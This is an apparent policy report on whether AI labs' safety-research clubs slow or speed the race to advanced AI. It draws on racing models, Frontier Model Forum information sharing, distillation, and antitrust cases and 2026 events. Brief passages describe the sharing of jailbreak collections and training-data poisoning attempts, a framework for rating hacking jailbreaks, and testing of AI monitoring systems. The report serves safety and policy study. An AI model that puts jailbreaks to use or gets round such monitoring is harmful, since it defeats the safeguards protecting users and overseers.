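Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they don't rule out the other two. Evaluations are difficult because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how much harm it could do, and the methods they use can also improve products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress towards it. Testing the systems that monitor an AI seems less risky than testing the AI itself.

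Security research has the same difficulty. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a committee of the US Congress by the director of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, describes AI agents that can find unknown software flaws by themselves. The same agent can help defenders fix flaws or attackers exploit them.

Bucknall and colleagues sorted the research areas using examples and argument, and didn't measure how much capability sharing each area would leak. They also left out training methods that make models behave better, such as training on human feedback. The areas they found easiest to share would help people check an AI system or agree on rules for it, but would do little to make the system itself safer.

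Verification could still slow a race indirectly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back at lower levels of danger if they can detect cheating sooner. A club that developed a reliable way to check how rivals use their chips would make an agreement to slow down more practical, even if the club never limited anyone's speed.

During the Cold War, rivals were able to share one safety technology without giving much else away. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive details of the weapons, and that both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation. The arms race continued anyway, and the two countries' combined stock of warheads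 grew until the mid-1980s.

### How safer AI could make the race faster

In Gan's model, better safety research leads labs to slow down less, which offsets some of the added safety, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Labs delay until another month would remove too little danger to be worth it. If better safety research has already removed much of the danger, another month removes less, so labs stop delaying sooner.

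Gan tested this by raising the share of compute that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%. Racing labs responded by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%. By Gan's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46% if the labs had kept capability research at 50%. If labs spent the same 25% on safety but followed a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

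The labs that spent 75% of their compute on research and 25% on safety had none left for customers. They could do this only because revenue doesn't enter their payoffs. Real companies have to serve customers to pay for their chips, so they would probably speed up less.

Gan also varied how much safety researchers learn in a month while leaving the safety share at 5%. The takeoff periods in this table follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates:

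| Safety learning compared with the baseline | Probability of catastrophe if labs kept to 50% research | Research share when labs race | Takeoff period when labs race | Probability of catastrophe when labs race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 95% | 14.6 months | 89% |
| The same | 75% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 16.9 months | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 15.6 months | 59% |
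| Twice | 32% | 95% | 14.6 months | 44% |

The faster race cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk at the three higher rates of learning. But speeding up isn't always a mistake. When learning is 1.25 times as fast, labs under a common rule also raise their research share, from 0.06% to 0.22%, and their risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

A safety club would have much the same effect as faster learning. Suppose that when three labs pool their safety research, each learns as much as one lab with three times the safety compute. By Gan's formula, they would learn about 37% faster. The table then implies a probability of catastrophe of 59% to 66%, and a takeoff period one to two and a half months shorter than without the club. Sharing every capability finding would reduce the probability to 6%.

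Pooling safety discoveries would achieve nothing if the three labs would have made the same discoveries anyway, or if each lab cut its safety research to a third and relied on the others for the rest. Gan rules out this free-riding by fixing the safety share.

The top row of the table shows that better safety research can also slow the race. If researchers learn very little in a month, a lab gains little by waiting, so it races as fast as it can. When learning speeds up from 0.75 times the baseline to the baseline, labs cut their research share from 95% to 50%. Nobody knows which row best describes real AI labs.

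#### Which safety findings could backfire?

The kind of finding that teams share matters in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams gain speed by skipping precautions. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, which left a 40% chance of disaster.

Suppose a shared finding cuts the slowdown from taking precautions by a fifth. A trailing team would now have to skip more precautions to overtake the leader, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.75 and still win, which lowers the probability of disaster to 25%.

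Now suppose that the finding instead removes a fifth of the danger that remains at each safety level. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.6, the probability of disaster would fall to 32%. But overtaking has also become less dangerous for the laggard. If *p* is the probability that the leader's AI works, the laggard accepts defeat only as long as

(1 − *e*)*p* ≥ *p* − 0.8Δ, which means *p* ≤ 0.8Δ/*e* = 0.48.

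To stop the laggard from overtaking, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.35. The probability of disaster rises to 52%, so the finding has made both teams less safe.

A quicker way to test a model before release makes precautions easier to take, while a better way to contain a model that misbehaves could make it less dangerous to skip other precautions. A club should therefore be more careful about relying on containment methods than on testing methods, unless its members also agree not to cut back on other precautions.

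#### When better safety research makes restraint possible

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back by keeping their AI in step with safety research. With the growth rates used earlier, suppose there is a 7% chance of disaster in each year that AI is ahead of safety. The firms can't sustain restraint if safety advances at half of AI's full speed. If a club raised that to three quarters, they could, and they would slow AI to the same pace.

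If the chance of disaster were 18%, the firms could hold back even without the club. A club that made safety research faster would then let them speed up from half of full speed to three quarters without getting ahead of safety. So a safety club is most likely to slow developers who now race because they would lose too much by holding back.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The leading American developers already have something like a safety club in the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that dates from July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed an agreement to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what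 this covers:

- Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent, and attempts to poison training data.
- Threats include people who try to break into or manipulate AI models, and the methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern include helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

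Sharing is voluntary and confidential, and the Forum says its procedures protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. A member that reports a dangerous capability also tells its rivals something about how advanced its AI is, though a lab that wanted to hide its progress could withhold the report.

#### Has the Forum changed what its members do?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It gave no example of a model that a member had changed or delayed as a result.

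Outsiders can't easily check how the sharing works. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details about it. The forum comment leaves open how the Forum would enforce the agreement, if at all, because the full text isn't public.

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's work could plausibly change what companies do. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a shared way to rate jailbreaks that help with hacking. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and discover. Companies could use the ratings to decide which flaws to fix first, but the Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

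The Frontier Model Forum has also allocated more than $10 million for security research and evaluations, according to Meserole. That is a tiny sum for companies the size of its members. Most of the titles in the Forum's *Publications* concern how to test models, set limits on acceptable risk or keep systems secure. These are mostly protocols and evaluations, so it isn't surprising that competitors are willing to share them.

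Members might share more if they were more certain about the law. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control rules allow, and a briefing by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections to encourage sharing. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. A safety club has good reason to share with outsiders, since it benefits from making every lab safer.

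*Frontier Model Forum*, an article on a marketing website, retells a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese developers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Meserole treats unauthorised distillation as a safety problem, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. But stopping it also helps the three companies stay ahead of their Chinese competitors. A club that calls itself a safety club can therefore serve some of the purposes of an intellectual property club without its members sharing their capability findings.

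#### Agreements beyond the Forum

Labs can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in a 2025 trial that Felstead cites. Felstead suggests that labs could go further and agree to pause development if their models crossed certain safety thresholds. Unlike sharing test results, a pause would limit the speed of development.

OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three now plan their own standards body. Such cooperation carries some legal risk.

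The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it could reduce the danger by improving safety, but each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

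## Whether sharing spreads capabilities faster

A club that shared capability findings could speed up AI development instead of slowing it down. Its members would spend less time repeating one another's experiments and less money on lawsuits. Developers that are behind could catch up. Some findings would also leak, so capabilities would spread faster to developers and users who didn't have them.

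### Less duplicated work

Sharing saves effort only if labs are running the same experiments, and it speeds up AI progress only if they spend what they save on more research. The potential savings are large. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that most of the compute AI labs pay for goes to experiments.

Labs don't publish how much their experiments overlap. Suppose three labs each spend 60% of their research compute on experiments, and half of those experiments are the same at all three. If they divided up the duplicated experiments, each lab would free 20% of its research compute. In Gan's model, speed rises with the square root of compute, so each lab could progress about 10% faster. They would also learn from experiments that only one of them had run, which could help more.

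But the labs might not use the savings for research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's example, two firms that shared everything cut their research spending by three quarters and progressed no faster. Labs that could still get ahead would probably put the spare chips into research, while labs that couldn't might use them to serve customers. So reducing duplication is most likely to speed up AI if the club has failed to end the race.

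### Money saved on lawsuits

Linda Biel, SAIL's manager, told Scherer that its founders hope to speed up AI by freeing money and staff from patent disputes. This would make a big difference only if developers were spending a lot on disputes that a club could prevent, and if a shortage of money were holding back their research.

A club seems unlikely to speed up AI development much by saving its members legal costs or protecting them from court orders. Patent disputes typically cost millions of dollars, while private investment in American AI came to $109.1 billion in 2024. If a club saved its members $100 million a year in legal costs, that would be less than 0.1% of the investment. A court order to stop using an important training method could cost a lab far more than its legal fees, but a club wouldn't bind the outside plaintiffs who have brought most of the recent patent suits.

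### Bringing laggards to the frontier

Sharing findings helps a lagging lab catch up if it lacks ideas, but not if it lacks chips. Good ideas already spread fast. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs produced reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, although little information about it was public.

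A club would remove the guesswork, but a laggard would still have to train a new model. That might take three months, during which the leader would move further ahead.

A shortage of chips is harder to overcome. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Under Gan's square-root rule, a lab with a tenth of its rival's research compute would progress just under a third as fast, even if both had the same findings.

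Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations could make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because the leaders copy too. Some innovations also save more compute in bigger training runs, so the lab with the most chips gains most from them. A club that pooled these innovations could speed up the leading labs without helping the others catch up.

### What outsiders can already get

A leak from a club matters less if outsiders would soon have had the finding anyway. One rough guide to how soon they would have had it is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models.

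*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had reached a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of benchmarks, found that the lag from January to May averaged four months, or six months by a stricter test. The average from 2023 to October 2025 had been three months.

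The real gap is probably wider, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public tests. In April, DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, put it about eight months behind, using tests that included some that aren't public. These comparisons also leave out models that closed labs haven't released.

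Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap for hacking was six to seven months in October. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

Even a capability that is several months old can do harm once anyone can download it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

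If a club leaked a finding, outsiders would probably get it some months before they would have found it themselves. One leak wouldn't change much, but a steady flow could keep outsiders closer to the frontier for as long as it lasted.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Outsiders can also learn from a model without a leak, by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and concluded that it had significantly shortened their development time and cut their costs.

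It isn't clear how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. The newsletter Interconnects argued that distillation contributed at most a little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and credited the model to good work on data, algorithms and training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the accusations don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

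Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times as far. It works less well for very small models. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics test. Of the models that learned from R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

A club could openly allow the distillation that these companies are accused of doing secretly. If distillation made a laggard's compute four times as effective in all its research, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. By Gan's rule, the laggard would then progress at about 63% of the leader's speed instead of 32%. This probably overstates the gain, because distillation helps a lab match an existing model more than it helps it discover something new. But catching up would make it easier for the laggard to overtake the leader later.

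Closed labs are getting better at preventing distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect by about 90 to 99%.

That may or may not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from Claude. About 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion, still enough by that standard, but a 99% cut would have left only 1 billion. If the defences work, a place in a club that shared models would be worth more, because outsiders would lose a cheap way to keep up.

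### A patent pool designed to spread technology

The Medicines Patent Pool is an example of a pool that tries to spread a technology. It persuades drug companies to license their patents, then licenses them cheaply to generic drug makers, who can sell the drugs in certain developing countries. By 2017, four of the nine companies that sold brand-name HIV drugs had joined, according to UMass Amherst.

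In *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries*, Galasso and Schankerman (2024) found that licensing jumped as soon as a patent entered the pool. More firms also entered the market and sales rose, but both effects were much smaller. The pool bundles many countries into one licence, so a firm can be licensed in countries where it never sells.

Wang (2019), in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, found that the supply of generic drugs increased substantially and that research increased too. Wang explained in The Conversation that firms outside the pool could look for new uses and combinations of existing drugs, while brand-name companies in the pool could spend more on developing new drugs.

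This is evidence against the idea that sharing always leads innovators to cut back on research. But the drug companies gave up little by sharing, since they licensed sales in poorer countries and could still charge high prices in rich ones. Members of an AI club would be helping companies that compete for the same customers, so they would have more reason to cut back.

The Medicines Patent Pool also had the largest effect where patent protection was strongest, which suggests that it worked by giving firms permission they lacked. Most AI developers already have permission to use patented methods, or act as though they do, but they lack unpublished methods and chips. An AI club that shared only patents would therefore spread capabilities much less than the medicines pool spread drugs.

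A club that shared methods could spread capabilities more, and more dangerously. A firm that learns to make an HIV drug threatens no one, but civilian nuclear assistance may have encouraged some countries to seek nuclear weapons.

### Why openness could leave no room to pause

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expects the short-run effects of developers being open about their code, research and capabilities to be mostly good. Software and scientific ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so more people benefit when their owners give them away.

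Openness might weaken the incentive to invest in research, but companies have other reasons to do research they will publish. Bostrom mentions that doing research helps them keep up with the state of the art, because people who do original research are better at understanding and using other people's.

The long-run effects are harder to judge and depend partly on whose welfare counts. Faster progress could benefit people alive now who might otherwise die before advanced AI arrives. Someone who cares equally about all future generations has more reason to accept a delay that makes a catastrophe less likely. Openness could also stop a small group from keeping the benefits of AI to itself.

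Bostrom worries mainly that openness could make the race closer just before advanced AI arrives. Winning might then be incompatible with "any safety method that incurs a delay or limits performance".

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and wants to spend four months making its AI safe. It would still be two months ahead afterward. If sharing has cut its lead to three months, the same work would leave it a month behind, so the leader may skip it. A method that makes the AI safer but weaker creates the same problem, because a leader with a small advantage can't give up much performance without losing its lead.

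Raschka's figures suggest that closed labs may have little room to slow down even now. If open-weight developers kept up their current pace and a closed lab stopped improving its models for four months, anyone might then be able to download a model just as good. Catching up would probably take longer in practice, since followers get many of their ideas from the leader and would have less to copy.

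This argument assumes that rivals keep racing while the leader pauses. In Gan's ideal case, labs share everything immediately, so they would have no reason to race. Bostrom's worry therefore applies mainly to partial sharing, which brings rivals closer but still lets one of them get ahead. He is much more favourable to openness about safety measures and about what developers want their AI to do, which he thinks is plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations.

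### Is a lead worth chasing if rivals can copy it?

A supporter of the club could reply that a lead is worth less if rivals can soon copy it, so labs will spend less to get one. Suppose a better model earns its developer an extra $500 million a month until someone matches it. A six-month lead is then worth $3 billion and a two-month lead $1 billion, so the developer would pay $2 billion for a six-month lead but not for a two-month one.

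The argument is sound within limits, and it partly explains why full sharing works in Gan's model. But since 2023, open-weight models have followed closed ones within about three or four months on average, and this hasn't stopped closed labs from racing. Perhaps they would have raced even harder if their leads had lasted longer.

The reply is also weaker when the benefits of being first are permanent. If customers never switch, or the winner gains a decisive advantage, it makes little difference that a rival has the same technology two months later.

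Leaders can also protect a lead by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers. That would make distillation harder, but it would also hide their progress, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

### What happens when more labs reach the frontier

Sharing could also create new competitors for the labs already at the frontier. Gan calculated how labs would behave if there were two, three or four of them, each with its own chips and its own private research:

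| Number of labs | Danger that a month's delay must remove before a lab accepts it | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% a month | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Four labs spend 95% of their compute on capability research, the most they can, because the model reserves the other 5% for safety. Labs race harder when there are more of them, for two reasons. Each is responsible for a smaller share of the total danger, so it ignores more of the harm it does, and each has more rivals to take the prize from. The prize stays the same size as labs join, so it becomes a smaller part of what they all stand to gain. This weakens the incentive to race, but not enough to offset the extra competition.

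A club that brings a fourth lab to the frontier without sharing everything could therefore make the race worse. This is most likely if the new lab already has plenty of chips and mainly lacks good methods. Amazon may be closer to this position than a small company with few chips, since it runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses and its Ergo model is about six months behind.

Partial sharing would also make a head start less valuable, which could cancel out the effect of the extra lab. Under Gan's formula, four labs would have the same incentive to hurry as three had before if a head start counted for about a quarter less. If it counted for half as much, four labs would race less hard than three did without the club. The danger is a club that shares enough to create a new competitor but not enough to make a head start much less valuable.

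These results assume that an extra lab adds no danger of its own. If every lab chooses the same research share, the total danger is the same for four labs as for three, and each lab is responsible for less of it. This assumption might be reasonable if the danger depended only on how advanced AI was, but a fourth lab could also have its own accident.

Gan tried holding the danger per lab constant instead, so that each new lab adds to the total. The formula then gives 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so a fourth lab would make each of the others race slightly less hard. The probability of catastrophe still rose with every lab Gan added, up to five.

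## When an agreement to slow down breaks competition law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is supposed to keep rivals competing. A club that slowed AI would do so by giving its members less reason to compete, so regulators might object to the effect its supporters want. Regulators have already acted twice against car makers that held back a technology together, and the American car makers did it through a royalty-free patent club.

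### The car makers' pollution patents

In 1955, soon after scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars, the American car makers agreed to share their patents on pollution-control devices without charging each other royalties. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the industry's trade association and four of its members: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The department accused them of using the agreement and a series of private understandings to avoid competing over the devices.

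Drivers had little reason to pay extra for a cleaner car, since other people got most of the benefit. Inventors therefore depended on regulation for their reward. Under a 1960 law, California would require pollution controls on new cars once it had approved two devices, so a company with an approved device could expect its rivals to need a licence.

Suppose four equal companies together sell a million cars a year, fitting a device costs $20 a car, and they can't pass the cost on to buyers. If one company invents the device and charges the others $10 a car, it collects $7.5 million a year in royalties and spends $5 million fitting the device to its own cars, leaving it $2.5 million ahead. Each of the others loses $7.5 million. With royalty-free sharing, every company loses $5 million whoever invents the device. A company's advantage from inventing it rather than letting a rival do so falls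 from $10 million a year to nothing, and all four companies would rather nobody invented it.

When the labs in Gan's model share every finding, they likewise stop competing for the prize. But the car makers' club slowed a technology that protected the public.

According to the Justice Department, the companies agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models before fitting cars outside California with a device that sends fumes from the crankcase back into the engine. Some companies had been willing to fit it a year earlier. In 1964, the department alleged, they agreed to try to keep exhaust controls off Californian cars until the 1967 models. That plan failed because California approved four devices from companies outside the car industry. The car makers then found they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

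The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They ended the 1955 agreement and promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls and not to swap unpublished technical information about them. They also had to license their existing patents free to anyone who asked, which extended to outsiders the royalty-free licensing that had been limited to the club's members.

This case is the closest precedent for a patent club that worked as a brake, but it doesn't prove that sharing alone slows research. The accusations never went to trial, and the department also accused the companies of agreeing directly on when to fit the devices. The delays it described were also short, about one model year each.

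The case is more worrying for a club that shares safety research. Earlier calculations suggested that AI labs would gain by giving safety findings away, because a disaster at a rival would hurt them too. Car makers, by contrast, suffered very little from their rivals' smog. If most of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders, labs might treat safety measures the way car makers treated pollution controls, as an expense they could all avoid until one company showed the measures were feasible. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company, Anthropic, has tried to make AI companies compete on safety. Free sharing could weaken that competition.

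### The German diesel case

In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies admitted taking part.

Diesel cars can inject a liquid called AdBlue into their exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank lets a car use more of the liquid between refills. From 2009 to 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, and shared enough about their plans that none had to fear a rival would clean its exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission found that they all had the technology to exceed the legal requirement.

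The companies hadn't fixed prices. The Commission had never before treated collusion over technical development alone as a cartel, so it reduced the fines. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank.

Developers who agreed not to train AI above a certain level would be making a promise similar to the car makers', since each could do better but would agree not to. The car makers' agreement left the public breathing dirtier air, while the AI developers' might protect the public, but American courts may not be allowed to give that difference much weight.

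### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, whatever their motives or results, including agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

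An agreement to pause AI development could easily count as a restriction of output, Felstead argues, because companies would be promising one another to develop and supply less. He applies the law to four versions of a plan by Alaga and Schuett, in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| Version of the pause | What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
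| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | They promise one another to test their models, report failures and pause | High, because a court could condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, and all pause when any developer's model fails | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still stops its rivals |
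| Legal requirement | They pause because a law tells them to | None |

The shared auditor might help persuade a court to use the rule of reason. Courts have applied it where rivals need some common rules to offer a product at all, as sports teams do. But AI companies can sell AI without agreeing to pause, so the comparison with sports is weak.

OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a rival that is close to artificial general intelligence and to start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing by itself without breaking Section 1. But the two companies would presumably have to agree on how OpenAI would assist, and Felstead thinks a court might treat that as an agreement to restrict output.

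#### Can safety justify an agreement?

In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant can't use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself is harmful.

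This is a serious problem for a club meant to slow AI. In Gan's calibration, coordination makes a catastrophe much less likely, which would matter far more to most customers than a better chatbot. But a court that followed the engineers' case strictly might refuse to count this reduction in risk, because it isn't a benefit to competition.

The companies' lawyers could answer that safety is part of a product's quality and courts count improvements in quality. This argument is fairly strong for a shared test that makes every member's model more reliable. It is weaker for a slower pace, which customers would experience mainly as a longer wait for better models.

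Customers might get something in return for waiting. Gan notes that a common rule moves computing power from capability research to customers. In his baseline, labs that race leave 45% of their compute for customers, and labs that follow the common rule leave about 95%. Customers would therefore get much more use of an AI model that improved much more slowly. Gan's analysis doesn't include prices or demand, so he can't say whether customers would be better off.

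### What legal protection could a club get?

Sharing research is much easier to defend than agreeing to pause. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason. Someone who wins an antitrust case can usually collect three times their losses, but only their actual losses if they sued a qualifying venture that had notified the government in advance.

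The act covers joint experiments, the testing of models and the exchange of research results, so an AI club could fit its definition well. It doesn't cover agreements that divide markets or restrict how a member sells its products, and Felstead concludes that the act may not protect a pause. It also protects members only when they are making or carrying out a contract, so casual cooperation between laboratories might not be protected.

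Even a club that qualified would have to pass the rule of reason, and the act requires courts to consider the effects on competition in research and development. American law is therefore most favorable to clubs that speed AI up. A club could defend pooling findings to avoid repeating experiments, but it would have no good defense for pooling them so that nobody would bother to do research, especially if its founders had written down that this was the purpose.

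The members' lawyers would still have one good argument, which is that the club doesn't need a contract about speed, the kind of agreement courts are most likely to condemn outright. In Gan's model, labs that share every finding slow down without agreeing to. Such a club could reach the same pace as a common rule with less legal risk, though regulators can also object to the sharing, as they did in the 1969 case.

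Whether a club is lawful also depends on which labs belong to it. Under joint guidelines issued in 2000 on cooperation between competitors, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) normally presumed that a research venture was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. To be an effective brake, a club should include every serious contender, which would leave no such substitutes, so it wouldn't have qualified for this presumption. A smaller club can't rely on it either, because the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

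#### Asking the government first

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department explains how it would respond to a proposed arrangement. The department can reply that it doesn't presently intend to sue or that it will sue, or it can decline to say.

A favourable letter would reassure a club's members, but it describes only the department's present intentions. A later administration could take a different view, and the letter wouldn't stop a customer or a rival from suing. Felstead suspects that AI companies had not asked for one by late 2025 because, if the department refused to answer, they would have drawn its attention to the plan and learned nothing.

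Companies that only want to share safety information probably need less protection. Felstead expects most joint testing and accident reporting to survive the rule of reason. Members could still get into trouble if they also shared commercial plans or agreed on prices. A lab that lends a rival an unreleased model for testing might also reveal when it plans to release it, and two labs that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models would be fixing prices even if they spent the money on safety.

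### The calls to slow down in 2026

These questions became urgent on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay. He wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and added that "progress will still seem fast". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly supported him.

Amodei knew that his plan might be illegal. He asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation between the companies, either through a standards body or by issuing antitrust waivers (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

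Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the three were working together, but he disagreed with Amodei about the law. He said OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety, and pointed to airlines as companies that already help one another with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

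Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they were describing different things. Airlines tell one another about faulty parts and near misses without agreeing to fly fewer planes. Existing law may well allow AI companies to warn one another about dangerous models, as Lehane said, but a joint decision to develop AI more slowly might still need the waiver that Amodei wanted.

#### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

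On 21 September, nine days after the essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that an antitrust suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, who would get worse models for their money than if the companies had kept competing.

To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a lawsuit can't go ahead just because several companies behaved alike in a way that suited them all. The plaintiffs need facts that point to an agreement. A public essay and two approving replies are weak evidence, since executives can agree with each other in public without promising anything. Several weeks of private talks are more suspicious, but the companies can answer that they were discussing testing and auditing, not speed.

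Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next model was legal if the company decided on it alone, but could be illegal if it waited because a rival had promised to wait too. Antitrust law is therefore most tolerant of restraint by a single company, but Gan finds that such restraint reduces the danger far less than a common rule does.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could discourage cooperation. A company that expects to answer questions in court about every meeting with a rival will hold fewer meetings, or will send lawyers to limit what its researchers say.

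#### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called fears that AI could threaten human existence "a hoax". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the terms of the president's bargain with the companies: press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

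Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- A separate internal team makes sure that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The companies still have until 31 December to hire the auditors. The accord contains no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish what the auditors find. It acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

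Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose how much compute to devote to capability research. Audits don't change the number of rivals, the size of the prize or how much a head start improves the odds of winning. If Congress made the four layers compulsory, each company would still set its own pace.

Gan's model may understate how useful audits would be. It doesn't represent how audits would work, and an auditor who found that an AI model was dangerous could embarrass the company into delaying it.

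Leaving out speed also makes the accord much safer legally, because companies that agree to hire auditors aren't agreeing to produce less. The main risk comes from their promise to meet regularly and set standards. Gan reports that the law firm Crowell & Moring has flagged this as a possible antitrust concern. Meetings about safety standards are lawful in themselves, but they would give executives a chance to discuss release dates.

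#### The planned standards body

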